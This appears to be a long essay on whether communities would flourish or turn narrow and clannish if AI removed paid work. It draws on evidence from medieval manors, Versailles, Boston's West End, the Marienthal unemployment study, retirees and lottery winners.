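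The difficulty of leaving explains more. Once serfs could leave, villages shrank and some disappeared. But that difficulty can't explain why people at Fordington were still making rules for their pasture in the 1630s, long after serfdom had ended. By then tenants stayed for the right to graze animals, which came with their holdings. In 1570 a full holding there let its tenant graze four horses, three cows and ten sheep. People without land had no such stake in the village, and their neighbours often wanted them gone.

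Shared resources, and the work of looking after them, are therefore the best of the three explanations. But five manors are a small sample, and court rolls record quarrels and duties, not friendships. The people of Cratfield may have enjoyed each other's company without needing many by-laws.

The case of Horstead still supports the conclusion. In 1598 tenants there petitioned to divide up the common land. At least 12 of the 18 who signed for them had served as jurors, whose job for two centuries had been to protect the common. King's College, Cambridge, the lord of the manor, agreed in 1599, and the jurors brought no more cases about the common after that.

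## Circles in which a job gave no status: Versailles, wealthy American women and Boston's West End

At Downham and Worfield, villagers with a stake in the land tried to control or keep out people without one. Collier expects much the same in a world without jobs. She thinks people can live good lives without work but not without the respect of their peers, which in such a world would come from their group. What one member does would then reflect on the others, so they would watch each other and be careful about whom they let in.

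Her evidence comes from French courtiers, rich women in an American city and Italian-American labourers in Boston. The courtiers and the rich women did little or no paid work, while the labourers worked for a living but their jobs earned them little respect.

### The relational sector

Collier builds on a forecast by Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas defines the *relational sector* as the part of the economy where customers pay partly for human involvement, as in teaching, nursing, therapy, live music and handmade clothes. He reasons that as machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people have more money left over and spend more of it in this sector. Prices there stay high because replacing the person would destroy part of the value, so the sector takes a growing share of spending and jobs.

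Farming's share of American jobs fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now, although people eat more. Imas and a colleague asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the price bidders paid by 44% for a print made by a human and by 21% for one made by AI. The economist Philip Trammell replied in the comments that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep giving us other things to buy.

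Trammell doubts that the relational sector will be large. Collier accepts that it may be, and adds that people will get these jobs through whom they know. That is doubtful for much of the sector. Patients want a nurse who is kind and can find a vein, and most of them have never met her. If nurses and teachers still win respect by being good at their jobs, working life in the sector would look a lot like it does now. Collier's cases are more relevant to a future in which even these jobs have gone, or go to friends and relations.

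### Courtiers at Versailles

The duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, left memoirs of life at Versailles. Collier writes that nobles there did not work for pay. Some governed or fought, but a noble who wanted more income used his connections to get land or a lucrative post at court. They filled their days with plays, operas and feasts, some of which lasted a week. People went to the theatre to see who else was there and whether anyone's clothes hinted at a change of allegiance.

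At Versailles, respect came from birth and precedence. Saint-Simon spent much of his life disputing which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a particular hat in front of dukes. He despised the king for raising his illegitimate children above their rank and for letting talented commoners run the country. A courtier who gave offence risked losing the favour he needed for his next post.

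Norbert Elias, in *The Court Society*, saw elaborate court etiquette as part of how a violent warrior class learned self-control. Antoine Lilti, in *The World of the Salons*, read the writings of Paris salon hostesses and their guests and found that they talked mostly about politics and one another, and seldom about philosophy.

Saint-Simon was a disappointed man, so Collier compares him with Catherine the Great, who was open-minded and admired Voltaire. Her memoirs of the court at St Petersburg describe the same gossip and lack of privacy. But both writers were deeply involved in court politics, and a noble who preferred his garden would have had less reason to write about life at court.

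### The women who ran the charities

For *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied wealthy women in an unnamed Midwestern city. Only one had a job. Their husbands worked, though for some this meant managing the family's money. According to Collier, the women entertained, supported their husbands and made sure their children married suitably, but they spent most of their time volunteering. They sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony orchestra and hospitals, where they raised money from other rich people.

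The women owed their position to their families, most of which had lived in the city for generations. They all belonged to the same few clubs, and nearly all had joined the Junior League, an exclusive women's service organisation that was a route to seats on the more important boards. One woman from an equally grand family elsewhere still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into the city. Many of the volunteers did not want the charities' paid staff, or the people the charities served, to have much say in running them.

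The women Ostrander studied seem to have had little need to punish anyone. One explained that a woman brought up this way could not imagine doing anything else. About a third disliked volunteering and did it anyway. Others enjoyed it because it fitted around their families or gave them responsibility that no employer would have offered them. One told Ostrander that she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful". The money may still have done good, since an orchestra can use a gift to pay its players even if the donor thinks the committee was a waste of time.

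Collier calls this a pleasant but small life. It is also a life among people who worked. She quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's remark that a rich American felt he owed it to public opinion to spend his leisure on business or public duties. Ostrander's women felt a similar pressure, and they responded by taking on something much like a job, with meetings, responsibilities and colleagues. They might have done something else in a post-work economy where people felt less pressure to work.

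### Evenings in the West End

The sociologist and city planner Herbert Gans lived in Boston's West End from October 1957 to May 1958, shortly before the city demolished most of it. In *The Urban Villagers* (1962) he described its Italian-American residents, many of them the children of immigrants from Sicily and southern Italy. The men worked, mostly in unskilled or semi-skilled jobs that they could easily lose. *The Old Neighborhood*, a review of the book in *Commentary*, reports that they saw work as a necessary evil. They did not expect a career and worked enough to pay for the life they cared about.

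That life took place in what Gans called the peer group. Boys and girls formed separate gangs in the street and kept them until they married. After that, a couple's circle consisted of brothers, sisters, cousins, in-laws and a few childhood friends. They met in one another's flats several evenings a week and stayed late, talking about weddings, old times and what other people had been up to.

Gans liked these people and thought their way of life had a great deal to offer. The West End Museum's *Herbert Gans* quotes him as saying that the group was "certainly as close, as warm" as middle-class friendship, and that its members probably had more obligations to each other. West Enders were rarely alone and could count on company without arranging it. There was little crime, and homes were clean even in old buildings. *Remembering the West End* (Ramsden and Smith, 2017), a history of the research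 there, adds that people treated the street as part of their home, and that the group made up for a common lack of relatives nearby.

The strength of these ties became clear when the West Enders were evicted. The psychologist Marc Fried studied them afterwards and concluded that most were grieving in the full sense of the word, though the depth of their grief varied widely. Boston City Archives' *Remembering the West End* reports that former residents still identify with the neighbourhood decades later, and that the redevelopment authority apologised in 2015. Few people mourn a place where they were miserable, though some of the grief was surely for the flats and streets, and for having no choice.

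In return, members had to conform. They gained respect by being loyal and amusing company, and Collier notes that they showed off about many things but never about their jobs. Other children bullied a boy who did too well at school. A man who preferred serious television dramas to boxing was ridiculed and had to watch the boxing, according to Commentary, and friends disapproved of anyone who saved money for himself instead of entertaining them properly. The group also punished promiscuity in women and effeminacy in men. Gans thought West Enders conformed more than people in any suburb.

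The mockery resembles the way the Ju/'hoansi insulted a hunter's meat. But a Ju/'hoan who left camp could join relatives at another waterhole, while a West Ender who rose socially usually lost his friends. One family that had moved to a slightly better town told Gans that nobody visited because "they think we're rich".

West Enders also expected each other to marry within their own ethnic group, or at least their religion. Collier reports that they distrusted neighbours of other origins who had lived there all their lives. Ramsden and Smith note that Fried, by contrast, often remarked on how little ethnic tension there was. Both can be true, since people can live peacefully beside neighbours they don't trust or socialise with.

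### Why the West End could not save itself

In 1953 the city declared the West End a slum. It planned to clear 48 acres, where about 2,700 families lived, and build expensive flats there. Collier blames the residents' repeated failure to organise on the peer group, whose members were used to being equals and distrusted anyone who set himself up as a leader. They had no unions or parents' associations, and Irish clergy ran their parish.

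But some residents did organise. The West End Museum's *The Committee to Save the West End* describes how more than 500 people crowded into a city council meeting in May 1953. The committee later distributed leaflets and took a lawsuit to the state's highest court. Hundreds came to a public hearing in November 1957, and over 500 people rallied in May 1958. That is about one in fifteen of the 7,500 people who lost their homes, a fair turnout for a working-class neighbourhood with almost no formal organisations.

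In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter offered an explanation based on who knew whom. Suppose six friends are close only to each other. If one hears about a protest meeting, the news reaches the other five and stops there. None of them knows anybody who can vouch for the protest's leader, so they have little reason to trust him. Acquaintances, whom Granovetter calls weak ties, carry news and trust between circles. People often make acquaintances at work or in clubs, but few West Enders worked in the neighbourhood and hardly any belonged to an organisation. In Charlestown, another working-class part of Boston, most men worked locally and belonged to many organisations, and residents defeated the city's plan.

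Gans disagreed. According to *Weak Ties* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2020), he replied that when the West End was demolished, nobody in Boston had yet stopped such a project, and important local institutions supported it. Charlestown's fight came years later, and according to the National Park Service's *Urban Renewal and New Schools Arrive in Charlestown*, people there mobilised because they had seen what happened to the West End. Gans had also found that a few people carried news between the peer groups, so the circles were not completely closed. Residents did not think of the West End as one neighbourhood until the city threatened it. They cared about their own street, shops and friends.

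Granovetter admitted that his account was speculation, because nobody had mapped the residents' acquaintances. Gans's reply better explains why the West End lost, since the council approved the project unanimously and federal money was paying for clearances across the country. Granovetter's idea may still help to explain why the resistance did not grow. It also suggests that people without jobs could lose ties outside their own circle, because workplaces are among the few places where such ties form.

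### Did the lack of status from jobs make these circles narrow?

West Enders had jobs, so their case is evidence about jobs that bring no respect rather than about free time. Gans also had another explanation for the narrowness. He thought that people whose bosses exploited them and whose politicians were corrupt were right to rely on family, and he wrote that this habit of putting family first was becoming less important as economic conditions improved. If poverty was the cause, a rich post-work economy need not become clannish. But better conditions in the 1950s included better jobs, so we cannot use Gans's observation to separate the effect of money from that of work.

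Versailles also differs from a post-work economy in that one man handed out the offices and the land. Courtiers schemed for his favour, but a citizen with a legal right to a payment would have no one to flatter. The danger of scheming would return if officials or companies decided case by case who got how much. Rank at Versailles also came before the leisure. Dukes inherited their rank, and not working for pay was one way they showed it. Collier concedes part of this. Following Elias, she says court life grew out of centuries of feudal institutions, and she thinks our own society would start from a much saner place.

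The same pattern appears in very different classes, which supports Collier's argument. A French duke, a rich Midwestern wife and a Boston labourer had almost nothing in common except that none of them gained respect from a job. Yet all three spent a great deal of time on gossip or on keeping up the right connections, and all three belonged to circles that were hard to enter. The lack of status from work probably had something to do with this. Collier adds that Michael Young and Peter Willmott made broadly similar arguments about working-class neighbourhoods in London, as did Henri Coing about those in Paris.

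Gans's comparison with the suburbs also supports her. Both groups had jobs, but middle-class people got status from theirs and conformed less. They were also richer and better educated, so status is only one possible reason for the difference.

However, Collier hand-picked her cases, and other groups that watched and excluded people, such as the medieval villages, did have work. In these groups, as at Versailles and in the West End, members needed one another for something they could not easily get elsewhere, whether grazing, a post at court or company in the evening.

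People in a post-work economy might also belong to several circles at once. Willemyns points out in *At least you're likable*, a reply to Imas, that an economy built on human presence need not rank everybody on a single scale. A woman whom her neighbours dislike could still be the star of her choir. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Gans later found that people who moved to the new suburb of Levittown largely re-created their former way of life. This gives some reason to think that old habits, such as respect for skill, may survive after the jobs have gone.

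### Friendship between people who don't need each other

Collier's underlying worry is about freedom, and she traces it to eighteenth-century Scotland. She draws on Allan Silver's article *Friendship in Commercial Society* (1990) to explain that Adam Smith, David Hume and Adam Ferguson thought markets had made true friendship possible. Before impersonal markets and bureaucracies, people relied on kin and allies to survive, so even affection was partly a transaction. Once people could earn a living by dealing with strangers, they could choose friends out of what Smith called natural sympathy rather than need. Smith hoped this sympathy would grow into a morality that reached beyond family and clan.

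This is almost the opposite of Brink Lindsey's view that people form strong bonds because they depend on each other. The West End suggests that both views are partly right. West Enders' ties were strong enough that most people grieved at losing them, but those ties also determined what a man could watch on television.

Smith's argument can also be used against Collier's forecast. Wages freed people from their patrons because the money came without personal favours, and an unconditional state income would do the same. A person with such an income could leave a circle that bullied him and still eat. Collier answers that money is not enough, because people who rely on their circle for respect depend on it in a similar way, and Ostrander's women had plenty of money but still kept to a narrow range of friends and activities.

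There is good evidence that jobs provide this respect. In the late 1930s the Federal Writers' Project collected life stories from thousands of elderly Americans, and a 2025 analysis of them found that work mattered to these people as much as family and community did. They valued doing a job well and having others notice, whether or not the job was a vocation. In the early 1970s the broadcaster Studs Terkel interviewed workers in Chicago who complained less about boring tasks than about bosses who spied on them or talked down to them. But neither source shows that the respect has to come with a wage, and West Enders admired good talkers, who were not paid for talking.

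## Marienthal and the unemployed: what happens to social life when jobs disappear

Between July 1929 and February 1930 the textile factory at Marienthal, a village south-east of Vienna, closed one department after another. Two years later three-quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment payments. Marienthal is the closest thing to a direct test of whether more free time makes small communities flourish. With 1,486 inhabitants it was too big to be a village-like community in the strict sense. But people lived close together in company housing, most families had worked in the same factory, and they now had all day for the twenty or so clubs and societies they ran.

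### How the researchers studied the village

*Marienthal* (first published in German in 1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes what the closure did to the village. The three belonged to a small research group in Vienna. Their colleague Lotte Danziger lived in Marienthal for about six weeks from December 1931, and others kept visiting until May. The team wanted no one there only to observe, so while taking notes they also handed out clothes, held free medical consultations and taught a course in cutting patterns.

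The researchers opened a file on every family, wrote down the life stories of 32 men and 30 women, and had 80 people fill in a time sheet with one entry per hour. They also counted library loans and club members. Towards the end they noticed that men crossed the village more slowly than women, so they hid behind a window with a watch and timed people on the main street.

Forty years later, Lazarsfeld admitted that the team had never stated how it chose its samples and had sorted families into types by intuition. The counts of library loans and club members are therefore more reliable evidence than the descriptions of people's moods.

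### Men's days and women's days

A 33-year-old man wrote on his time sheet that from ten to eleven in the morning, "in the meantime midday comes around". For the next hour he wrote "empty". He gave another whole hour to visiting a shop three minutes from his home. Jahoda and colleagues found the other men's sheets much the same, so they gave up analysing single hours and classified each half-day by its main activity. The figures are percentages:

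| Main activity | Men, morning | Men, afternoon | Women, morning | Women, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting at home, strolling, standing in the street | 35 | 41 | – | – |
| Workmen's Club | 14 | 16 | – | – |
| Small chores and idleness | 31 | 21 | 9 | 38 |
| Housework, washing, firewood, allotment, repairs | 12 | 15 | 85 | 50 |
| Looking after children | 6 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Radio, handicrafts and the like | 2 | 2 | – | – |

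The dashes mark categories that the researchers did not use for women. The small chores in the women's columns include sewing, which could fill an afternoon, so 38% overstates how idle the women were.

On the main street, 46 of 68 men stopped at least twice, but only 5 of 32 women did. The team could time only people who walked far enough without stopping. Of these, 18 of 33 men walked at two miles an hour, a very slow stroll, compared with 4 of 17 women. The figures show that the men walked more slowly than the women, but not whether the men had slowed down since the factory closed, because nobody had timed them before.

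Jahoda and colleagues conclude that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed. They were awake for about 14 and a half hours a day, compared with 13 for the men, and cooking, washing and mending worn-out clothes filled most of that time. But many had previously worked eight hours in the factory and done the housework at night, so their total work had fallen a great deal. Nearly all of those who told their life stories wanted the factory back, and not just for the wages. One 29-year-old said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Although these women had less work than before and lived among the same neighbours, they felt lonelier.

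### What became of the clubs

Before the closure the village had been known in the area for its dances and its carnival. Afterwards most organised activity shrank.

| Activity | Years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Library loans | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
| Members of the Social Democratic Party | 1927–31 | −33% |
| Members of the German nationalist athletic club | 1927–31 | −52% |
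| Members of the German nationalist glee club | 1927–31 | −62% |
| Members of the socialist child welfare society | 1927–31 | −25% |
| Members of the cycling club | 1927–31 | None |
| Members of the cremation society | 1927–31 | +19% |

The cost of taking part explains little of this. The library had abolished its borrowing fee and recently acquired more books, and the clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing. The Social Democrats' paper lost far more subscribers than a lighter one that cost more than twice as much. Most of the organisations that kept their members saved them money. The cycling club made it easier to get the insurance that cyclists were legally required to have, and the cremation society spared families a sudden bill.

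Some of the decline came from people moving away. The glee club's singers were mostly office staff, who left as soon as the factory closed. About 60 other people had emigrated since 1930, 47 of them under forty, and the emigrants were probably among the most energetic residents. Some clubs recovered from the first shock. The theatre club put on four plays in 1929 and ten in 1930, although its manager complained that he had to push people to act. The wrestlers and footballers disbanded their clubs and started them again a year later.

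People did work to grow food. Of the 478 families, 392 had an allotment, and some grew roses and carnations where they could have grown potatoes. But nobody weeded the paths of the large park opposite the factory, though the park had once been the pride of the village.

### Company, kindness and denunciations

Friendships and family ties held up better than the clubs. About 80 men came to the Workmen's Club each day, mostly to play cards and chess, and two-thirds of them were between 22 and 35. One December evening an old man there told how he had given up poaching after meeting a ghost. Another claimed to own a cross between a bustard and a goat, and a younger man said he had turned a tiger inside out in the jungle. They told stories until eleven, much as the Ju/'hoansi did by the fire.

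Neighbours also helped each other. One woman brought soup for the children next door, and in another family a child ate at a neighbour's house three days a week. Fist fights after political meetings, once common, stopped. Jahoda and colleagues suspect this was because everybody now shared the same fate.

There was more spite, too. In 1928 and 1929 the authorities received nine anonymous letters accusing people in Marienthal of working while drawing relief. In 1930 and 1931 they received 28, and 21 of those accusations were false.

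The relief rules encouraged such letters. Anyone who did any work for pay, even payment in kind, could lose their relief. One man lost his for helping to fell trees in return for firewood, and a woman lost hers for delivering milk and taking some home to her children. Villagers normally exchange favours like these, so the rules discouraged the unemployed from taking part in ordinary village life. This is a good reason not to treat Marienthal as a fair test of what people do with free time.

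### Lost structure or lost income

Jahoda later turned what she had seen at Marienthal, and in her other research on unemployment, into a theory of why joblessness harms people. As Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, explain, she distinguished the manifest benefit of a job, which is the pay, from the five latent benefits, which nobody intends:

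- **Time structure:** a job divides up the day, the week and the year.
- **Social contact:** a job brings people together regularly with others outside their family.
- **Status:** others respect a person with a job, almost whatever the job is.
- **Activity:** a job makes people do things, and Jahoda thought that most of us are idle unless somebody sets us goals.
- **Collective purpose:** a job makes people feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.

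Jahoda thought that people need all five, and that hobbies and voluntary work usually provide too little of them or provide them too irregularly. On this view, an unemployed person with a generous income would still suffer.

The psychologist David Fryer replied in 1986 that the main damage comes from losing the income. He argued that people who are short of money and don't know how long the shortage will last lose control over their lives and stop planning ahead. In a post-work economy, a secure state income would prevent most of the harm if Fryer is right, but would leave much of it in place if Jahoda is right.

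What happened at Marienthal fits both theories, since families lost the job and, on average, three-quarters of their income at the same moment. One of the study's own findings supports Fryer. Jahoda and colleagues put families into four groups and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for family size:

| Attitude | Schillings a month |
|---|---|
| Unbroken: still making plans and looking for work | 34 |
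| Resigned: orderly household, but no plans or hopes | 30 |
| In despair: orderly household, deep depression | 25 |
| Apathetic: household and children neglected | 19 |

The researchers estimate that 70% of all families were resigned, 23% unbroken and 7% in one of the two worst groups. Five schillings a month determined whether a family could buy sugar or have its shoes mended. But the researchers knew each family's income when they judged its attitude, which may have made the link between income and attitude look clearer than it was.

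Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, tested the two theories against each other by asking 248 unemployed people about their wellbeing, their money worries and how much of each latent benefit they had. The results partly supported both theories. Money worries explained the most variation in wellbeing, and among the latent benefits status mattered most, followed by time structure and purpose. Contact and activity mattered least. Creed and Macintyre say that all five latent benefits contributed, but Chan and colleagues, summarising the study in their review for Google DeepMind, say that contact and activity did not. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether poor wellbeing came before or after the money worries and the lack of latent benefits, and depression may also make people judge their finances more negatively.

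Paul and colleagues later combined 106 such studies, mostly from Australia, Europe and North America. The first column below shows how much more of each benefit employed people report than unemployed people, in standard deviations. A gap of 0.94 in feeling respected means that the average employed person feels more respected than about four-fifths of the unemployed. The second column shows how strongly each benefit is linked to mental health when the other five are held constant, where 0 means no link.

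| Benefit | Gap between employed and unemployed | Separate link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Together the six explain 19% of the differences in people's mental health, so most of those differences have other causes. The figures count against the idea that a state income would be enough, because status, structure and purpose each matter separately from money. But they also weaken Jahoda's claim that only a job can supply the latent benefits. Homemakers reported about as much of these benefits as employees did, and more than the unemployed of each one except social contact, which is what the women of Marienthal missed. Paul and colleagues suggest that many homemakers are on leave from a job and still draw status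 from it, but they had few studies of homemakers.

### Friends, clubs and the workplace

According to Chan and colleagues, unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family than people with jobs do, and in some cases they are more likely to be among the most sociable. European surveys give little support to the common assumption that adults find most of their company at work and end up alone if they lose their jobs. Unemployed people do take less part in clubs and in outings that cost money, but this seems to be mostly because they are poor, not because they have lost a place to meet people.

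In the pooled surveys, employed people report somewhat more social contact, which seems to contradict this. But the two findings may be about different things. Jahoda meant regular contact with a range of people beyond the family, and somebody without a job can see his friends more often and still meet fewer people. Chan and colleagues also report that the unemployed mix largely with others who have no job, perhaps to avoid feeling looked down on. If so, they lose the kind of acquaintances Granovetter thought the West End lacked, rather than their friends.

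At Marienthal, too, people left their clubs but kept their friends. Poverty may have kept them away even from clubs that cost almost nothing to join, because a family also needed decent clothes to be seen in. One father had cut up his jackets and overcoat to make clothes for his children, and said he didn't have to go out. But people also borrowed half as many free books as before, which they could have read at home, so low spirits must have played a part.

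*The Benefits of Work* (Aitken, Cannon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 90 sources covering nearly 70,000 people. Its results suggest that having less social contact helps explain why unemployed people are more distressed, but not why they are less satisfied with their lives. Money worries, lower status and a weaker sense of purpose partly explain the lower satisfaction.

### The norm to work

Status depends on what other people expect, and in most rich countries they expect an able-bodied adult to have a job. Chan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 29 studies, which found that unemployment does more harm in countries where this norm is stronger. Men usually suffer more than women, presumably because others expect them more strongly to have a job and they have fewer respected roles outside work.

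Some of the best evidence on how the expectation to work affects unemployed people comes from those who go straight from unemployment into retirement. In a German study, they became clearly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the age at which they could retire early, again without a significant rise in state payments or social activities. They had as little to do as before, but they were no longer expected to work. Retirement also ends the pressure to apply for jobs and the worry about losing benefits, so this change in expectations may not account for the whole improvement.

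A British study found that unemployment hurts less when a person's partner, other adults in the household, or many people of the same sex in the region are also out of work. The regional finding is surprising, since a new job is harder to find where many people are unemployed. Part of the reason may be that where jobs are plentiful, people without one are more likely to have other troubles.

The norm of having a job began to loosen in the first months of unemployment at Marienthal. One woman recalled that at first she had thought her husband was the only man who couldn't find work, and had kept sending him out to look. Two years later, 52% of the men wrote "unemployed" as their occupation on their time sheets. Jahoda and colleagues suggest that where only some people lose their jobs, despair may set in at a higher income than in Marienthal, because the unemployed compare themselves with neighbours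 who still have work.

### Deaths after plant closures

Losing a job harms health as well as mood. Researchers in Denmark followed workers whose plants had closed, since a closure puts the healthy out of work along with the sick. People who lose their jobs one at a time may already have been ill or drinking, which makes the effect of job loss harder to isolate. According to Chan and colleagues, the workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later. If 2 in 1,000 would otherwise have died in a year, a 79% increase would mean between three and four deaths. Suicides rose, as did deaths and hospital stays due to traffic accidents, alcohol and mental illness.

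Denmark has a generous welfare state, so government support does not remove the danger, though it does seem to reduce harm. In another study, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans. Within the United States, unemployment affects suicide risk and health less in states that pay higher unemployment benefits. But attitudes to work also differ between America and Europe, so benefits may not explain the whole gap.

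The effects can outlast the unemployment. A German study found that people were still less happy at least five years after finding new work, though a recent American study casts doubt on such lasting effects. The unemployed are much less satisfied with their lives as a whole than people with jobs, but they may feel no worse from day to day, because they spend more time on things they enjoy.

The Danish researchers also found that losing a job increased deaths more where local unemployment was high. This seems to conflict with the British finding that unemployment hurts less in such places. Both can be true if having unemployed neighbours takes away the shame but the shortage of jobs makes people poorer for longer.

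### If most people had no job

When most people lack jobs, the shame of unemployment probably fades, but the lack of money does not. A post-work economy that paid everybody a decent income would deal with both. The people of Marienthal had time but little money, and they had not chosen to stop working. Marienthal is therefore strong evidence that free time alone doesn't revive a community, but much weaker evidence about free time with a good income.

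Two findings from the village still give reason to doubt that less work would bring back village life. The women did not become more sociable when their total work fell, and they missed the factory as a place to be among people. The men had plenty of company but rarely did anything together. Either might have changed with more money or more time. The researchers saw the village only two years after the factory closed, when people had barely stopped hoping it would reopen.

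AI is also unlikely to take everyone's job at once. Chan and colleagues expect the social norm of working to persist as long as many people still have jobs, so those who lose theirs first would face the full stigma. They might also drop out of the organisations that could have given them something to do. In 1932 hardly anyone in Marienthal had a job, yet only seven of the 37 members of the village's Young Socialist Workers were unemployed. When one of the group's officers lost his job, he resigned and gave up politics.

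## People who no longer need to work: retirees, lottery winners, cash recipients and Gulf citizens

Unlike the people of Marienthal, retirees, lottery winners, recipients of unconditional cash and many citizens of the Gulf states have an income that does not depend much on how hard they work, so they are better evidence of what people do when they have both time and money.

Chan and colleagues cover most of these groups in a September 2026 review, and they attribute differences in wellbeing to choice, substitutes for the job, and social norms and safety nets. They selected studies of wellbeing by judgement rather than by a fixed procedure, and did not examine where people without jobs live or who they live among. Records of house moves, new building and social life offer some clues about this.

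### What replaces the job in retirement

According to Chan and colleagues, more than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, and this has been true for decades. One researcher followed people through retirement and found that the wellbeing of about 70% hardly changed. Another 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and 5% steadily improved, often because they had left a stressful or unhappy job. No group stayed worse off permanently, but the samples included only people who lived for about eight years or more after retiring, so they leave out many of the sickest.

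Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced to retire, for example because they fell ill, lost a job or had to care for a relative. In several countries, these retirees report lower wellbeing than people who retired by choice, even after researchers adjust for health and income. Some of them are probably among the 25% whose wellbeing dipped before it recovered.

Retirement also seems to reduce mental ability. Two economists compared countries whose pension rules encourage people to stop working at different ages, and found that early retirement lowers scores on cognitive tests. Later studies in the United States and Britain had similar results. Comparing pension rules gives better evidence than comparing individuals, because failing memory may itself lead people to retire early.

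Older people who volunteer for an hour a week tend to be healthier, mentally sharper and more satisfied with life, and volunteering for more than two hours a week adds little. The benefits are greater when volunteers feel appreciated. Healthy people are more likely to volunteer, which probably explains part of the link. But if an hour or two a week is enough, Keynes overestimated how much work people need to be content when he suggested fifteen hours.

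Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, but those who are the main carers of their grandchildren are under more stress and have lower wellbeing. People may enjoy being useful mainly when they can decide how much to do, which is harder in a close community where everybody expects help.

### Where retirees live

Retirees could found villages if they wanted to, since they have time, many have a pension, and their friends stop work at about the same age. But most want to stay where they are. In a 2024 survey by AARP, the American association for older people, more than 70% of adults aged 50 and over wanted to remain in their homes and communities for the long term (*Building for the Future*).

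Those who do move usually stay nearby. Census figures for 2015 to 2019, reported in McKnight's Senior Living, show that 6.2% of Americans aged 65 and over had moved in the previous year, mostly over short distances. AARP's *Top 10 States Where Retirees Are Moving* gives a lower figure for 2025, just over 2.1 million people, or less than 4% of the age group. Nearly one in five of them went to another state. The moving company HireAHelper found that half of movers went no more than 11.7 miles, though a few long moves raised the average to 223.

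HireAHelper's *2024-2025 Retirement Study* counts 258,000 Americans who moved for retirement in 2024, about a third of them to another state. About four million Americans turn 65 each year, so there was roughly one such move for every sixteen people who reached that age. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Domestic Migration of Older Americans* notes that younger retirees who move for a warmer climate may leave family and friends behind, so they have to get to know new people.

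Some of them go to places that builders designed for retirees. Sun City in Arizona opened in 1960, and The Villages in Florida is now the best-known example. American law allows such developments to turn away families with children, usually if at least 80% of the occupied homes have a resident aged 55 or over. Builder's *The Active Adult Option* reports that about one million of the 39 million American households in this age group lived in age-restricted communities in 2007, or 3%, up from 2% in 2003. According to the National Association of Home Builders, about 47,000 of the homes started in 2025 were in such communities, or 3.45% of the total.

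Most residents of these developments live in places too large to be village-like, however many friends they have there. Sun City has around 40,000 inhabitants and The Villages more than 100,000. Residents may still find a circle of village size at a golf course or a craft club. Rental housing for active older people is closer to village size. Seniors Housing Business counts 875 such properties in the United States, with a median of 137 homes each, so a typical property has between 140 and 270 residents at one or two people per home. But these properties have only 129,000 homes in total. Even with two people in each, they would house less than half a percent of the 58 million Americans who were 65 or older in 2022, a figure from the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Housing America's Older Adults 2023*.

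Size is also only part of the definition. Villagers in medieval England had to clear drains and protect a common, but a landlord with 137 flats normally pays somebody to look after them. The tenants share a building and perhaps a swimming pool, and they can leave when the lease ends. If Lindsey is right that people grow close by depending on each other, such a place is the right size but has few of the shared tasks that would bring its tenants together.

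Many older people also live among people their own age without having joined anything. According to Builder, a quarter of homeowners aged 55 and over live where most of their neighbours are about their age. Some moved there for the company, while others presumably stayed as their neighbours grew old with them.

### Do lottery winners stop working?

Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. They take this as a sign that people value work for more than the money. But these figures depend on who answered the surveys and how much they had won, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

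For *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao wrote to 1,337 people who had won the lottery in Ohio or Iowa between 1985 and 1999. Only 16% of those who got the letter replied. After excluding people who had already retired and incomplete forms, the researchers had 117 winners, of whom 100 were still working. Most of the 100 worked full time for the same employer as before, while others had gone part-time or started a business. One was a 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million and called it "just a bonus that came my way".

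Lottery winners who saw work as central to their lives were less likely to quit, and the difference was largest among those who had won a great deal. But people who replied only after a second letter were less happy with their jobs than those who replied to the first. This was the only clear difference among 56 comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is not, the winners who never replied may have disliked their jobs even more and quit more often.

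The Swedish winners had smaller prizes, averaging just under $400,000 in today's money according to Chan and colleagues. Spread over 25 years, that is about $16,000 a year, too little for most people to live on. Furaker and Hedenus's *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, which surveyed Swedish winners in 2005, found that under 12% had quit.

British lottery millionaires behaved differently. A study by the consultancy Oxford Economics of the first 3,000 people to win £1 million or more on the National Lottery found that 59% gave up work straight away and 19% carried on, according to HuffPost UK's *Lottery Winners Carry On Working*. The others presumably left later or had no job to leave. In a 2024 survey by the lottery's operator, 39% of winners had handed in their notice and 21% had retired earlier than planned (County Press, 2024).

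The table also includes two figures from a 1978 study by H. Roy Kaplan, which Arvey and colleagues cite.

| Winners | Source | Share who stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish winners, average prize under $400,000 | Furaker and Hedenus | Under 12% |
| Ohio and Iowa winners, average prize $3.6 million in 1999 dollars | Arvey and colleagues | 14.5% |
| American winners of $50,000 | H. Roy Kaplan | About 25% |
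| American winners of $1 million | H. Roy Kaplan | Nearly 80% |
| British winners of £1 million or more | HuffPost UK | 59% at once |

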